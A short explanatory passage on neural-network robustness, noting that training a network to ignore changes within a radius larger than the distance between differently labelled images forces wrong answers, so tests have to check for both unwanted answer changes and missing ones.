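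Making a network less sensitive to small input changes can make it more likely to miss changes that should alter its answer. Suppose two images with different correct labels are 2 units apart, and training makes the network give the same answer for every image within 3 units of a training image. If either image is in the training set, the network must give both the same answer, and one of those answers is wrong. Tests therefore have to check for both unwanted changes in the answer and missing ones.
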